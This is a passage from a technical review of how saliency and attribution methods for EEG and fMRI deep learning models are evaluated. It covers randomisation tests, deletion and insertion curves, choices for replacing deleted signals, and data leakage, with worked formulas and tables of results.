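For the timing and frequency tasks, they measured what share of a map's total score fell on the planted signal. For location, the planted signal reaches every electrode to some degree, so they compared the whole pattern. With $M$ as the map and $A$ as the planted pattern, cosine similarity is

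$$\cos(M,A)=\frac{\sum_c M_cA_c}{\sqrt{\sum_c M_c^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_c A_c^2}},$$

which is 1 when the two have the same shape. They then scrambled the weights and, separately, the labels, and compared the new maps with the originals by correlation and SSIM. A similarity above 0.5 counted as a clear failure.

| Method | Timing | Frequency task | Location | Did the map change after scrambling? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
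| DeepLIFT, LRP, input times gradient | Best | Best | Good | Yes |
| Gradient | Good | Good | Good | Very little |
| Grad-CAM | Poor | Poor | Best | Yes |
| GradCAM++ | Worst | Among the worst | Very good | Very little |
| Guided Backpropagation | Good | Good | Poor | Very little |

The other five methods were ScoreCAM, LayerCAM, FullGrad, Deconvolution and Guided Grad-CAM. For each of the first four, the maps changed too little after scrambling in at least one task, and Guided Grad-CAM was among the worst at locating the signal. Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal recommend DeepLIFT or LRP in general, and Grad-CAM for locating the signal when it is clear. The gradient method found all three kinds of planted signal but revealed little about the particular network.

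The frequency result is weaker than its name suggests. The score measures whether a map marks the right moments and doesn't depend on which rhythm the map attributes to the network. The bursts lasted 400 to 600 milliseconds, roughly half of each recording, so a uniform map would place about half of its total on the burst and score about 0.5. The paper counts anything above 0.55 as sensitive. The timing test was much stricter because its peaks were 50 to 100 milliseconds wide, so a uniform map would score no more than about 0.1.

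Grad-CAM has trouble with timing because of the network's design. Four pooling operations each halve the time axis, so one time step in the last layers covers 16 samples, or 64 milliseconds, while the earliest planted peak was only 50 milliseconds wide. Each of these time steps also draws on more than half a second of the recording, and Grad-CAM stretches the coarse result back to full length. Its success with location also depends on a late layer that keeps the electrodes separate, and DSAINet has no such layer.

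The location scores need careful interpretation because the planted pattern is an activation pattern. A faithful map of a network that cancels shared noise would differ from that pattern, which may partly explain why DeepLIFT scored lower than GradCAM++ on location.

Simulating EEG establishes what is in the recording but gives only indirect evidence of what the network uses. The two match fairly well when the network is 99 percent accurate. A network that is 42 percent accurate has learned only part of the planted difference and probably relies on some accidental features of the noise. If so, a faithful map should mark those features too. The simulated recordings also contained no blinks, muscle tension or loose electrodes, which make real maps hard to interpret. The study tested only one generic convolutional network, which had no attention layers.

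### How a recording can draw its own map

The gradient passed the randomisation tests on images and failed them on simulated EEG. Part of the explanation may lie in how ReLU units work. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network with one small filter, a ReLU and a sum, and their argument carries over to a single EEG channel. Let the filter compute

$$u_t=w_{-1}x_{t-1}+w_0x_t+w_1x_{t+1},$$

and let $a_t$ be 1 where $u_t$ is positive and 0 elsewhere. The network's output is the sum of the positive $u_t$, and its gradient is

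$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_t}=w_{-1}a_{t+1}+w_0a_t+w_1a_{t-1}.$$

The recording determines which units are on and therefore where the gradient can be large. For example, a flat signal with one spike could pass through two very different filters. One picks out sudden changes, and the other takes a weighted sum of neighbouring values.

| Time point | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
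| Voltage | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Absolute gradient, filter (−1, 2, −1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Absolute gradient, filter (0.5, 1, 0.3) | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 0.3 | 0 |

The two maps have a correlation of 0.94. The spike is visible in both, so a reader might conclude that the network had learned to detect it, although neither filter was trained. The effect will be weaker in real EEG, which is never flat. But any strong rhythm or blink still switches units on and off in its own pattern, and if that signal is the one neuroscientists expect, the map will look physiologically right whatever the network has learned.

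This can't be the whole explanation, because photographs also have strong features and the gradient passed the test on them. Yona and Greenfeld's objection suggests another part. Every simulated recording contained one planted signal in noise, like a digit on a black page, and even an untrained network may respond most strongly to that signal. A better test would plant two signals in each recording and tie the label to only one. A method that described the trained network would have to leave the other signal out of its maps.

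The methods that did best may also have benefited from returning signed scores. The study used Captum, a software library whose gradient method returns absolute values by default, while its DeepLIFT and input-times-gradient methods return signed scores. Scrambling the model flips signs at random, which is enough to destroy the correlation between signed maps even if the bright areas stay where they were. If signs did help, DeepLIFT's advantage might shrink once researchers take absolute values and average them into a scalp map. Repeating the comparison on finished scalp maps would show whether it does.

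Randomised networks could also show how often a saliency map matches the literature by chance. Ma and colleagues could retrain their 50 depression networks with shuffled diagnoses, make a map from each, and count how many peak at F3, F4 or Fz. If 30 of the 50 did, a network that had learned nothing about depression would have about a 60 percent chance of a match, and the published frontal map would be weak evidence. It would be much stronger evidence if only one did. Unlike a guess based on random patches, this count would include the effects of the blinks, the cap and the smoothing.

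### Seven methods on real recordings

Real recordings contain no planted signal to check a map against, so Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Towards best practice of interpreting deep learning models*, checked maps against the network's behaviour and used random maps as a baseline. They trained two compact convolutional networks, EEGNet and InterpretableCNN, on three brain-computer interface data sets. In the first, 9 people imagined moving a hand, the feet or the tongue. In the second, 26 people received right or wrong feedback while spelling on a screen. In the third, 11 people drove in a simulator while alert or drowsy. They tested the networks on people left out of training.

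For each of about 1,000 recordings per data set, one test zeroed a short stretch of one channel, measured the change in the model's output, and repeated this 100 times at random places. The changes were then correlated with the total score that the saliency map gave each stretch. A second test deleted time points in order of their scores, from highest to lowest, and tracked the fall in predicted probability.

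The seven methods split into two groups. DeepLIFT, LRP, Integrated Gradients and input times gradient had median correlations from 0.4 to nearly 1. Deleting less than a tenth of the data, in the order these methods ranked it, brought the probability of the predicted class below 0.2. The gradient, Deconvolution and Guided Backpropagation had median correlations near zero and mostly did no better than random maps.

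Cui and colleagues explain the split with a network of one linear layer. Setting $x_i$ to zero removes $w_ix_i$ from the output, which is the score that the first group assigns. In the earlier example of a linear model, zeroing F3 lowers the output by 6 points and zeroing O1 lowers it by 10. These drops match the input times gradient scores, whereas the gradient alone gives scores of 3 and 1.

The design of the test therefore favours the first group. Taking absolute values puts the gradient at a further disadvantage, because zeroing a trough can raise the output where zeroing a crest lowers it, and an unsigned score doesn't distinguish between the two. The gradient might do well if researchers changed each voltage slightly and recorded the size of the change in output. But the claim that a network relied on frontal activity is about what that activity contributed, and removing the activity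 tests this more directly than changing it slightly. Given this result and the simulations, the gradient is a poor default for EEG.

Even the better methods were unreliable for single recordings. For imagined movement, with the longest stretches, the correlations ranged from about 0.6 to 1 for EEGNet but from 0.2 to 0.8 for InterpretableCNN. In one recording, the map marked CP3 as the most important channel, but deleting CP3 raised the predicted probability from 0.60 to 0.98. A similar-looking map of another recording did well on the same checks, so a reader could not have told from the first map's appearance that it was unreliable. Cui and colleagues recommend publishing these checks beside each map.

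Real recordings occasionally come with a known answer. Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues trained the foundation model LaBraM to detect heartbeats, which leave a small electrical trace in the EEG. The trace is largest at the electrode nearest the heart, which in their cap was Iz, low on the back of the head. Balanced accuracy was about 75 percent, and LRP placed almost all of its score on Iz in every run, though the sign of the score sometimes flipped.

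This check is useful because the recordings contain all the usual artifacts, and because it extends the evidence for LRP from convolutional networks to a transformer. Its weakness is that LRP, like input times gradient, tends to assign more relevance to electrodes with large voltages, and the heartbeat is largest at Iz. A map of the same network with scrambled weights would show whether Iz stands out even without training.

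### From electrodes to rhythms and sources

All these tests score electrodes and time points, whereas most findings in the literature concern brain rhythms and regions. *EEG-PRISM* (Shama, Amornsirikul and Venkataraman, 2026) converts such scores into scores for frequencies or brain sources without retraining the network. The conversion works whenever the recording $x$ is a linear function of the quantities of interest $z$, so that $x=Wz$. For frequencies, $z$ holds the strengths of sine and cosine waves, and $W$ holds the waves themselves. For sources, $z$ is activity in the brain, and $W$ describes how it spreads to the scalp.

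A network $f(x)$ is then also a function of $z$, namely $\tilde f(z)=f(Wz)$. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{\partial\tilde f}{\partial z_i}=\sum_jW_{ji}\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}.$$

For input times gradient, the score of an input is $s_j=x_j\,\partial f/\partial x_j$, so the slope equals $s_j/x_j$. Multiplying the chain rule by $z_i$ gives the new score:

$$s_i^{z}=z_i\sum_jW_{ji}\frac{s_j}{x_j}.$$

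The same formula holds for LRP, and for Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT with an all-zero reference. It preserves the total because $\sum_iW_{ji}z_i = x_j$.

A recording with two time points shows what the conversion adds. Let $x_1=z_1+z_2$ and $x_2=z_1-z_2$, so that $z_1$ is a constant level and $z_2$ an alternation. If the network computes $f=x_1-x_2$ and the recording is (5, 1), then $z_1=3$ and $z_2=2$. The scores for the time points are 5 and −1, which suggests that the network relies mainly on the first time point. The converted scores are 0 for the constant level and 4 for the alternation, which describes the network much better because $f$ does not depend on the level.

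Shama and colleagues tested the conversion on 400 simulated recordings in four classes, each with a source oscillating in a different frequency band. Three of the five networks, LaBraM, CBraMod and LUNA, are large pretrained models. The researchers trained the other two from scratch, although they call all five foundation models. They applied Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP to every network, but LRP only to the two trained from scratch, because they found no working version for the pretrained models. Across these 17 combinations, the converted scores identified the right frequency band in 94 to 100 percent of recordings.

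The networks may have contributed little to the near-perfect result. The formula multiplies each frequency's score by $z_i$, the strength of that frequency in the recording, so an absent frequency scores zero. The paper mentions no background noise in its simulation. If there was none, each recording contained little besides its own band, and the scores would have highlighted the right band for almost any network. A fairer test would add equally strong rhythms, unrelated to the class, in the other bands.

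Finding the source is harder, because 32 electrodes can't determine the activity of more than 5,000 possible sources. Shama and colleagues estimated $z$ with a standard method, sLORETA. They took the 5 percent of sources with the highest scores, found their centre, and assigned it to one of five regions. The centre was about 3 centimetres from the true source on average, and it fell in the right region in 60 to 69 percent of recordings. Guessing among five equally likely regions would give 20 percent. The headline figure of 69.2 percent is for the best combination, LaBraM with Integrated Gradients.

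They chose the source at random, so its location carried no information about the class. It is still a reasonable target, since the class rhythm in each recording came from that source. But sLORETA alone might have located the source, and the formula multiplies its estimate into every score. A map of $z$ alone, with no network involved, would test this. If that map also reached 69 percent, the attribution scores would not have helped locate the source. The paper reports no such map and no test with scrambled weights.

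Shama and colleagues also trained the networks to tell seizure from non-seizure in real recordings from 124 people with epilepsy. The networks did this with about 88 percent accuracy. About half the time, the highest-scoring of five regions in the first 30 seconds of a seizure matched the onset that clinicians had noted. But seizures began at the right rear of the brain in 45 of the patients, so always naming that region would be right for 36 percent of them. Seizures also produce large voltages where they start, which a map of amplitude would pick up.

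LaBraM separated 87 autistic people from 90 others with 66 percent accuracy. The converted scores for autism emphasised delta activity, and frontal regions drove the classification in both groups. The paper again compares its maps with the literature, here with earlier findings on delta power and the role of the prefrontal cortex. However, eye movements also produce slow frontal activity. The researchers selected artifact-free recordings, which makes eye movements a less likely explanation, but the conversion can't remove an artifact that cleaning has missed. sLORETA would assign it to sources in the brain, because the head model contains no sources elsewhere.

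## Tests that remove what the map marks

Cui and colleagues found that Integrated Gradients and related methods predicted the effect of deleting pieces of EEG much better than the gradient did. But they replaced every deleted value with zero, and a different replacement can change which method performs best in a removal test. The test's result also depends on what the researchers compare the map with.

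### Deletion and insertion curves

In a deletion test, the researcher ranks the inputs by their saliency scores and deletes the highest-scoring one. The researcher then reruns the network without retraining it, records the output, and continues down the ranking. If the map is faithful, the output should fall steeply as the share of deleted inputs grows. An insertion test starts with every input deleted and restores them in the same order, so the output should rise steeply if the map is faithful.

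Suppose a network uses four electrodes to distinguish imagined right-hand movement from imagined left-hand movement, and the gap between its two logits is the sum of 4 from C3, 2 from CP3, 1 from Fz and 1 from O1.

| Electrodes deleted | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most important first | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Random order, on average | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Least important first | 8 | 7 | 6 | 4 | 0 |

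The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) is the average drop over $K$ deletions,

$$\mathrm{AOPC}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[F^{(0)}-F^{(k)}\big],$$

where $F^{(k)}$ is the output after $k$ of them. A correct map scores (4 + 6 + 7 + 8)/4 = 6.25, a random order 5 and a reversed map 3.75. Most of the 6.25 is therefore no credit to the map, which earns only the 1.25 above random. Other papers report the area under the deletion curve, where lower is better. Here it is 2.75 for the correct map and 4 for a random order.

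For comparison, *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) reports deletion and insertion tests for Grad-CAM on 200 photographs of hand signs. The area under the deletion curve was 0.081, against 0.211 for random deletion, and the area under the insertion curve was 0.888, against 0.605.

In the four-electrode example, insertion adds no information because restoring an electrode brings back whatever deleting it removed. The two tests differ when electrodes duplicate each other, because deletion tests whether an electrode is necessary and insertion tests whether it is sufficient. If C3 and CP3 carried the same signal and the network needed only one of them, deleting C3 would change nothing, but restoring C3 alone would bring back everything the pair contributed.

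The size of a deletion's effect also depends on whether it is measured in logits or probabilities. Deleting C3 halves the logit gap from 8 to 4 but lowers the probability only from 0.9997 to 0.98, so a curve of probabilities would barely show the largest effect in the table.

### What replaces a deleted signal

A network requires a full array as input, so the researcher has to replace the deleted values with something. A single zero is an ordinary voltage, but no working channel produces a long run of exact zeros. Zeros can also create an abrupt jump at the edges of the deleted segment. At 200 samples per second, a 10-hertz rhythm with an amplitude of 20 microvolts changes by at most about 6 microvolts from one sample to the next, but if the zeros begin at a crest, the voltage jumps by 20. A filter that responds to sharp waves may react to that jump, in which case the output changes because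 of the deletion itself.

Using the channel's own average is hardly better, because filtering usually brings it close to zero. Random noise of the same variance avoids the flat line but spreads its power evenly over all frequencies, so it looks more like muscle activity than resting brain activity. *Predictive Surprise as Self-Grounding Concept Bottleneck for Interpretable Time Series* (2026) deals with a similar problem inside a network that describes each stretch of signal by a set of weights adding up to 1. These weights can't all be zero, so the paper also defines deletion as replacing them with equal weights or with the average weights from the training data.

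Researchers can instead fill a deleted electrode from its neighbours, which gives a realistic signal. But volume conduction spreads a source's signal to those neighbours, so filling in the electrode restores part of what the test deleted. A common scheme gives each of the four nearest electrodes a weight of 1/6 and each of the four diagonal ones 1/12. If a source adds 10 microvolts at the deleted electrode, 8 at the nearest and 6 at the diagonal ones, the filled-in value is 8 × 2/3 + 6 × 1/3 ≈ 7.3 microvolts, or about 73 percent of the deleted signal.

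Neighbouring electrodes can also compensate for a missing one when the researcher replaces its signal with zeros, provided the network already uses them. If a network averages F3, Fz and F4, zeroing F3 removes only a third of a frontal signal shared by all three, so each electrode looks unimportant when tested alone. This may be why removing the most important single region barely hurt the Parkinson's model described earlier. Removing whole groups of neighbouring electrodes would help, but it would make the test coarser.

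Retraining the network after each deletion removes the problem of strange inputs, since the new network learns from recordings with the same gaps. But the new network can also learn to use Fz in place of a deleted F3. The test would then measure how much information the recordings have lost, and a map that correctly identified the original network's dependence on F3 would appear to fail.

### Better than random

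*Cortical-SSM* (Suzuki, Nagashima and Sugiura, 2025) applied both tests to a network that classifies imagined hand movements. The network was trained on two public data sets, with 54 and 41 people, and correctly classified 81.6 and 87.1 percent of trials from people who were not in its training data. One of its two branches keeps the electrodes separate to the end, so a version of Grad-CAM can score each electrode. The published maps highlight electrodes C3 and C4 and a rhythm near 10 hertz, which is consistent with textbook neurophysiology.

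The other branch mixes the electrodes, so the scalp map describes only half of the network. The removal test is more valuable here because deleting an input affects both branches. On 100 recordings from each data set, Suzuki and colleagues deleted and restored inputs in the order of the map and tracked the probability of the correct class. It fell faster during deletion and rose faster during restoration than with randomly chosen inputs (p < 0.001). They conclude that the marked features are "causally relevant" to the predictions, but later warn against reading the maps as direct evidence of neurophysiological mechanisms. Both statements are right, because deleting an input shows that the network depends on it but doesn't show what produced the signal there.

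That distinction matters for one of the data sets, in which participants steered a cursor left or right on a screen and Suzuki and colleagues did not remove artifacts. If participants' eyes followed the cursor and the network used the signals from those eye movements, a faithful map would mark electrodes near the eyes and pass the test just as well.

Random deletion is also a weak control. A Grad-CAM map is smooth over time, so its highest scores form long stretches, while randomly chosen points are scattered and a network can often average across the gaps. A fairer control would keep the shape of the deleted patch and move it to other electrodes and times. Another would delete C3 and C4 in every recording, whatever the map shows. If that hurt the classifier as much as deleting the points the map marks, the map would have added nothing to what textbooks already say about where to look.

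The way researchers subtract the random baseline can also inflate a map's score. *Beyond Reconstruction* (2026), which evaluates networks that clean EEG, deletes five shares of the signal, subtracts the average effect of three random deletions and sets any negative result to zero. A map that scores 0.2 above random at one share and 0.2 below it at another then averages 0.1 instead of zero.

### The replacement can pick the winner

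Hsieh, Fang and Wei (2026), in *AIM*, compared three ways of replacing deleted EEG data: zeros, interpolation and a new method that uses adversarial values. They trained three compact networks separately for each person, using recordings from tasks in which people imagined movement, noticed errors or watched flickering lights.

An adversarial copy of a recording contains small changes chosen to make the network fail. Hsieh and colleagues compute it in ten steps,

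$$x_{t+1}=\Pi_\epsilon\big(x_t+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x \mathcal L)\big),$$

where $\mathcal L$ is the network's error, $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi_\epsilon$ keeps the copy within a distance $\epsilon$ of the original. They choose $\epsilon$ so that the full copy brings accuracy down to about chance. To "delete" an electrode, they take its values from the copy.

They then delete inputs in two orders, most relevant first (M) and least relevant first (L), and average the gap in accuracy:

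$$G=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\mathrm{Acc}(L_k)-\mathrm{Acc}(M_k)}{\mathrm{Acc}(\text{original})-\mathrm{Acc}(\text{all deleted})}$$

A faithful map should have a large gap and a random map none. These are their results for whole electrodes, averaged over tasks and networks:

| Map | Zeros | Interpolation | Adversarial values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.500 | 0.166 | 0.010 |
| Absolute gradient | 0.178 | 0.142 | 0.137 |
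| Random | 0.046 | 0.005 | 0.001 |

For time windows, the gap for a random map was 0.126 when masked values were replaced with zeros, 0.006 with interpolation and 0.003 with adversarial values. Hsieh and colleagues interpret a large random gap as bias in the masking. By this measure, interpolation does almost as well on EEG as their own method, which uses adversarial values.

I doubt that the random gap measures bias, though. In a random ranking, the top ten and bottom ten electrodes are both chosen at random, so the expected gap is zero however destructive the replacement is. The published figures also don't fit the formula, under which $G$ equals the average share of the possible loss under M, plus the average share of accuracy kept under L, minus 1. For random time windows filled with zeros, the paper gives 0.521 and 0.460 for these shares, which makes $G$ −0.019, not the published 0.126.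 Taking absolute differences could explain a positive figure, because chance differences would then add up instead of cancelling.

The share of accuracy lost under random deletion is a better sign of trouble. Zeroing randomly chosen electrodes removed, on average, 75 percent of the accuracy the networks could lose, compared with 48 percent for interpolation and 47 percent for adversarial values. Zeros do so much damage at any electrode that a good map has less room to outperform random selection.

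The more important result is the reversal in the table. Integrated Gradients is far ahead with zeros and close to random with adversarial values, while the absolute gradient keeps most of its score. (Recalculating the gaps from the two shares gives the same reversal.) The formulas explain why. Zeroing removes an input's whole contribution, which is what Integrated Gradients estimates when its reference is zero. An adversarial change moves each input by up to $\epsilon$ in the harmful direction, so to a first approximation it raises the error by

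$$\epsilon\left|\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial x_i}\right|,$$

which ranks inputs by absolute gradient.

In the earlier model $f=3x_{F3}+x_{O1}$, zeroing F3 lowered the output by 6 and zeroing O1 lowered it by 10. An adversarial decrease of 1 microvolt lowers the output by 3 at F3 and by 1 at O1. The tests rank the electrodes differently, and both rankings describe the model correctly. Zeroing or interpolation suits claims about what a network relied on, while adversarial values suit tests of which electrode is most vulnerable to small disturbances.

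Hsieh and colleagues also offer consistency as evidence for their method. A good test should rank the attribution methods similarly whether it deletes the highest-scoring inputs first or the lowest-scoring. For EEGNet on imagined movement, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.83 with adversarial values and −0.21 with zeros. Adversarial values were the most consistent choice in 17 of 27 EEG comparisons. But a test that always ranks one family of methods higher will also be consistent, and they acknowledge that consistency doesn't rule out bias. They also use plausibility to support their test of faithfulness, by showing that the map it ranks highest for imagined movement peaks over the expected motor areas.

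### Six methods on five foundation models

In *EEG-Xplain*, Ma and Wang (2026) applied removal tests to five EEG foundation models: CBraMod, LaBraM, EEGPT, EEGMamba and BIOT. They compared Integrated Gradients, SHAP, GradientSHAP (which averages gradients over several references), LIME, occlusion and Grad-CAM. Besides computing AOPC, they masked each electrode or time segment separately and correlated the resulting drops with the attribution scores. They used only recordings that the model classified correctly with a probability of at least 0.7.

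The strongest results are for depression, on the same public recordings as the DSAINet study. For CBraMod, Integrated Gradients scores had a rank correlation of 0.98 with the masking effects for healthy people and 0.97 for patients. With 19 electrodes, that is convincing evidence that the ranking predicts the effect of masking one electrode. The equally high correlations for occlusion are weaker evidence because occlusion itself works by masking.

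Ma and Wang also report that the maps agree with known markers. For healthy people, the top five electrodes include O1, O2 and Pz, which Ma and Wang had listed as relevant because of the posterior alpha rhythm. Five electrodes chosen at random would include all three 1 percent of the time, or somewhat more often if saliency rises together at neighbouring electrodes. For patients, three of the top five are among six frontal electrodes listed as relevant, and chance would produce a match at least that good 15 percent of the time.

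The two matches are partly the same finding, because these maps keep both positive and negative values. O1, O2 and T6 are among the top electrodes for the healthy class and the most negative for the depressed class, as expected with only two classes. The list of frontal electrodes is also based on frontal alpha asymmetry, but the maps by frequency band show nearly symmetrical frontal alpha. Ma and Wang treat this failed prediction as a match by suggesting that the model "likely implicitly integrates" the asymmetry.

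A large language model then receives the scores and writes a clinical interpretation. Ma and Wang count its judgement of physiological plausibility as supplementary evidence for the attributions. A language model trained on the depression literature can find support for a frontal or an occipital map as easily as a researcher can, and it has no access to the network's computations.

Agreement with the masking effects was much less reliable on a second data set, of normal and abnormal clinical recordings. With Integrated Gradients, it ranged from 0.98 for CBraMod on the abnormal class to −0.35 for BIOT on the normal class. The published table lists a single subject for each class, so these figures may describe only two people.

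The time segments gave the most contradictory results. For generalised periodic discharges, an abnormal pattern of repeated sharp waves, the correlations for CBraMod were 0.8 for four methods, −0.7 for occlusion and −0.9 for Grad-CAM. The occlusion result is worrying because occlusion and the test both mask parts of the signal and measure the drop, yet they ranked the segments in nearly opposite orders. They may have replaced the masked signal with different values, or masking one electrode at a time may have missed information that several electrodes shared.

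CBraMod divides each recording into only five segments, too few for most of these correlations to mean much. Spearman's rank correlation is

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $d$ is the difference between a segment's two ranks and $n$ is the number of segments. Five segments have 5! = 120 possible orders. Only one gives $\rho=1$ and one gives −1, so an exact two-sided test can't go below 2/120 = 0.017. Another four orders give 0.9 and four give −0.9, so the p-value for −0.9 is 10/120 = 0.083. Ma and Wang nevertheless mark −0.9 as significant at 0.05, and a perfect correlation for EEGMamba as significant at 0.001.

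They don't name their test, but the marks fit a common approximation, $t=\rho\sqrt{(n-2)/(1-\rho^2)}$, which is unsuitable for so few segments.

| Correlation with five segments | Exact p | Approximate p |
|---|---|---|
| ±0.8 | 0.133 | 0.104 |
| ±0.9 | 0.083 | 0.037 |
| ±1 | 0.017 | 0 |

In the results for BIOT, the table marks a correlation of 0.636 as significant but not one of 0.771, although both supposedly come from nine segments. With nine segments and no ties, $\rho$ must be a multiple of 1/60, and neither value is. A value of 0.771 is possible with six segments, so the number of segments may have varied between methods.

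All these correlations compare averages over many recordings. A better analysis would compute one correlation per recording, average these for each person and test whether the averages differ from zero across people. The strength of the evidence would then depend on the number of people rather than the number of segments.

### Plausibility against faithfulness in fMRI

None of these EEG studies measures both plausibility and faithfulness for several attribution methods. Thomas and colleagues did so in a 2022 functional MRI study that compared nine methods on the same networks.

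| Data set | People | States to tell apart | Test accuracy | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pain and rejection | 58 | Heat on the arm, photo of an ex-partner | 89.0% | 50% |
| Movement | 44 | Left or right fingers, left or right toes, tongue | 95.6% | 20% |
| Working memory | 44 | Pictures of bodies, faces, places or tools | 84.5% | 25% |

The input for each trial was a three-dimensional map of how strongly each voxel (a small cube of brain) had responded. The researchers trained ten networks per data set, each with a different random seed, and tested them on every fifth person, whose data they had kept out of training.

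To measure plausibility, they ran a standard statistical analysis on the brain responses and the same analysis on the attribution maps. They then computed the mutual information between the two results,

$$I(X;Y)=\sum_{x,y}P(x,y)\log\frac{P(x,y)}{P(x)P(y)},$$

which is zero if knowing a voxel's value on one map reveals nothing about its value on the other. They preferred it to a correlation because a network can recognise a state from voxels that become less active as well as from those that become more active.

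One brain-imaging study measured faithfulness by setting the highest-scoring voxels to zero, from none up to half of the brain, and recording the share at which accuracy first fell to chance. Zeros are less of a problem in this data than in EEG because a zero means that the voxel did not respond.

Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM matched the standard analysis best, followed by the gradient and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. The removal test roughly reversed this order, with accuracy reaching chance after fewer deletions for DeepLIFT, DeepSHAP, Integrated Gradients, LRP and input times gradient. Thomas and colleagues show the exact shares only in graphs, but the two groups of methods differed in the same way in all three data sets.

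The journal version, *Benchmarking explanation methods for mental state decoding with deep learning models* (Thomas, Ré and Poldrack, 2023), reports the same trade-off with retrained networks (89.3, 96.2 and 77.8 percent accuracy). It adds a second measure of plausibility, closer to what EEG papers do, that compares the maps with predictions from NeuroQuery. This program uses 13,459 publications to predict where a phrase such as "face perception" should show up in the brain. Gradient-type maps agreed better with these predictions too.

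Thomas and colleagues attribute this to redundancy. Neighbouring voxels respond together, so a network can recognise a state from a few of them. If ten voxels respond to faces and the network uses three, a perfect description of the network marks only those three, while the standard analysis marks all ten. In their example for faces, the standard analysis found the fusiform face area, which responds to faces, and several other areas. The gradient maps included these other areas, but most of the more faithful methods left them out.

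Redundancy explains why a faithful map can look incomplete, but it doesn't fully explain why the gradient scored worse on faithfulness. Part of the reason may be the test, since input times gradient uses the same slopes and did about as well as DeepLIFT. Suppose a logit is $3a+2b-4c$ and all three voxels have the value 1. The absolute gradient ranks $c$ first, and zeroing $c$ raises the logit from 1 to 5. Input times gradient keeps the sign and ranks $a$ first, and zeroing $a$ lowers the logit to −2. The absolute gradient does worse on this test because it ignores sign, although it correctly shows that $c$ has the steepest slope. If the test had used the adversarial replacement that Hsieh and colleagues used on EEG instead of zeroing, the gradient family might have been both more plausible and more faithful.

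### The gradient under randomisation

Thomas and colleagues also ran both randomisation tests. Networks trained on shuffled labels memorised 85 to 99 percent of them but stayed near chance on new data. Gradient maps changed a great deal in both tests, more than maps from LRP or input times gradient. In the simulated EEG of Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal, gradient maps changed very little, while LRP and input times gradient passed.

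The choice of similarity measure probably explains some of this. The EEG test used correlation and structural similarity, so flipped signs alone may have helped LRP and input times gradient pass. Flipped signs would not help with mutual information, the fMRI measure, because a map and its exact negative have a correlation of −1 but share all their information. Mutual information is therefore closer to what readers of an unsigned scalp map see.

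This can't explain the gradient's own results, because both studies used its absolute value. Those results may depend more on the data. Even an untrained network may respond to the single planted signal in each simulated EEG recording, whereas an fMRI map contains responses all over the brain. Applying both similarity measures to both kinds of data would separate these explanations.

### Does the trade-off hold for EEG?

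No EEG study appears to have repeated the full fMRI comparison. The closest substitute is Ma and Wang's tables, which list a faithfulness score and the top five electrodes for each method. Counting how many of the three expected electrodes (O1, O2 and Pz) are among those five gives a crude plausibility score. The results below are for EEGMamba and the healthy class of the depression data.

| Method | Correlation with masking effects | Expected electrodes in the top five |
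|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.91 | 3 |
| LIME | 0.84 | 3 |
| SHAP | 0.80 | 2 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.79 | 2 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.53 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM | −0.33 | 1 |

Here, more faithful methods tended to be more plausible, the opposite of the fMRI result. For CBraMod and the healthy class, Grad-CAM was the least faithful and least plausible method. EEGMamba showed no clear pattern for the depressed class, because every method except Grad-CAM found two or three of the six expected electrodes.

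This result comes from one data set and a coarse count, and the six methods don't include the plain gradient, which accounted for much of the fMRI trade-off. But it makes sense if EEGMamba does depend on electrodes at the back of the head. A more accurate map will look more plausible when a network relies on the electrodes that experts expect, and less plausible when it relies on a few of many redundant signals or on something else entirely.

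## Tests for shortcuts and for the signals a model depends on

A saliency map can pass every removal test without showing what a network has learned, because one electrode carries many signals. The electrode O1, for example, picks up an alpha rhythm that slows in Alzheimer's disease but also varies in frequency among healthy people. A network could use O1 to detect the disease or to recognise individuals, and its saliency map would look the same in either case.

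### Recognising the person instead of the disease

Suppose the training data include two patients, whose alpha rhythms peak at 8.2 and 10.4 hertz, and two healthy people, whose rhythms peak at 9.3 and 11 hertz. A network that memorises these four frequencies can correctly label any new segment from the same people. But it has learned nothing about slowing, since the second patient's rhythm is faster than the first healthy person's, and it would probably label a new patient at 9.4 hertz as healthy. Its saliency map would still peak over the back of the head and in the alpha band, where the disease could plausibly show.

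This kind of memory raises test accuracy when researchers cut each recording into short segments and divide the segments at random, because the same people then appear in training and testing. Brookshire, Kasper and colleagues (2024), in *Data leakage in deep learning studies of translational EEG*, measured the effect with published network designs. One data set had 49 people with Alzheimer's disease and 49 with memory complaints but no measurable impairment. Accuracy was 99.8 percent with random segments and 53.0 percent on new people. The confidence interval for new people (43.1 to 64.8) includes the 50 percent expected from guessing.

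*Window leakage in clinical EEG machine learning* (Aggul, 2026) found the same for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) and Parkinson's disease, using a random forest, which combines many decision trees, and 252 simple features such as alpha power at O1. The problem therefore isn't limited to deep networks. In *The role of data partitioning on the performance of EEG-based deep learning*, Del Pup, Zanola and colleagues (2025) used more than 100,000 trained networks to compare ways of dividing the data. Their data included the ADFTD recordings used by Ma and colleagues and in *PRiSE-EEG*.

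| Study | Task | Same people in training and test | New people | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brookshire and colleagues | Alzheimer's disease or memory complaints | 99.8% | 53.0% | 50% |
| Brookshire and colleagues | Seizure or no seizure | 79.1% | 65.1% | 50% |
| Aggul | ADHD or healthy | 95.6% | 61.0% | 50% |
| Aggul | Parkinson's disease or healthy | 92.0% | 56.2% | 50% |
| Del Pup and colleagues | Parkinson's disease or healthy | Nearly 100% | 85.4% (best design) | 50% |
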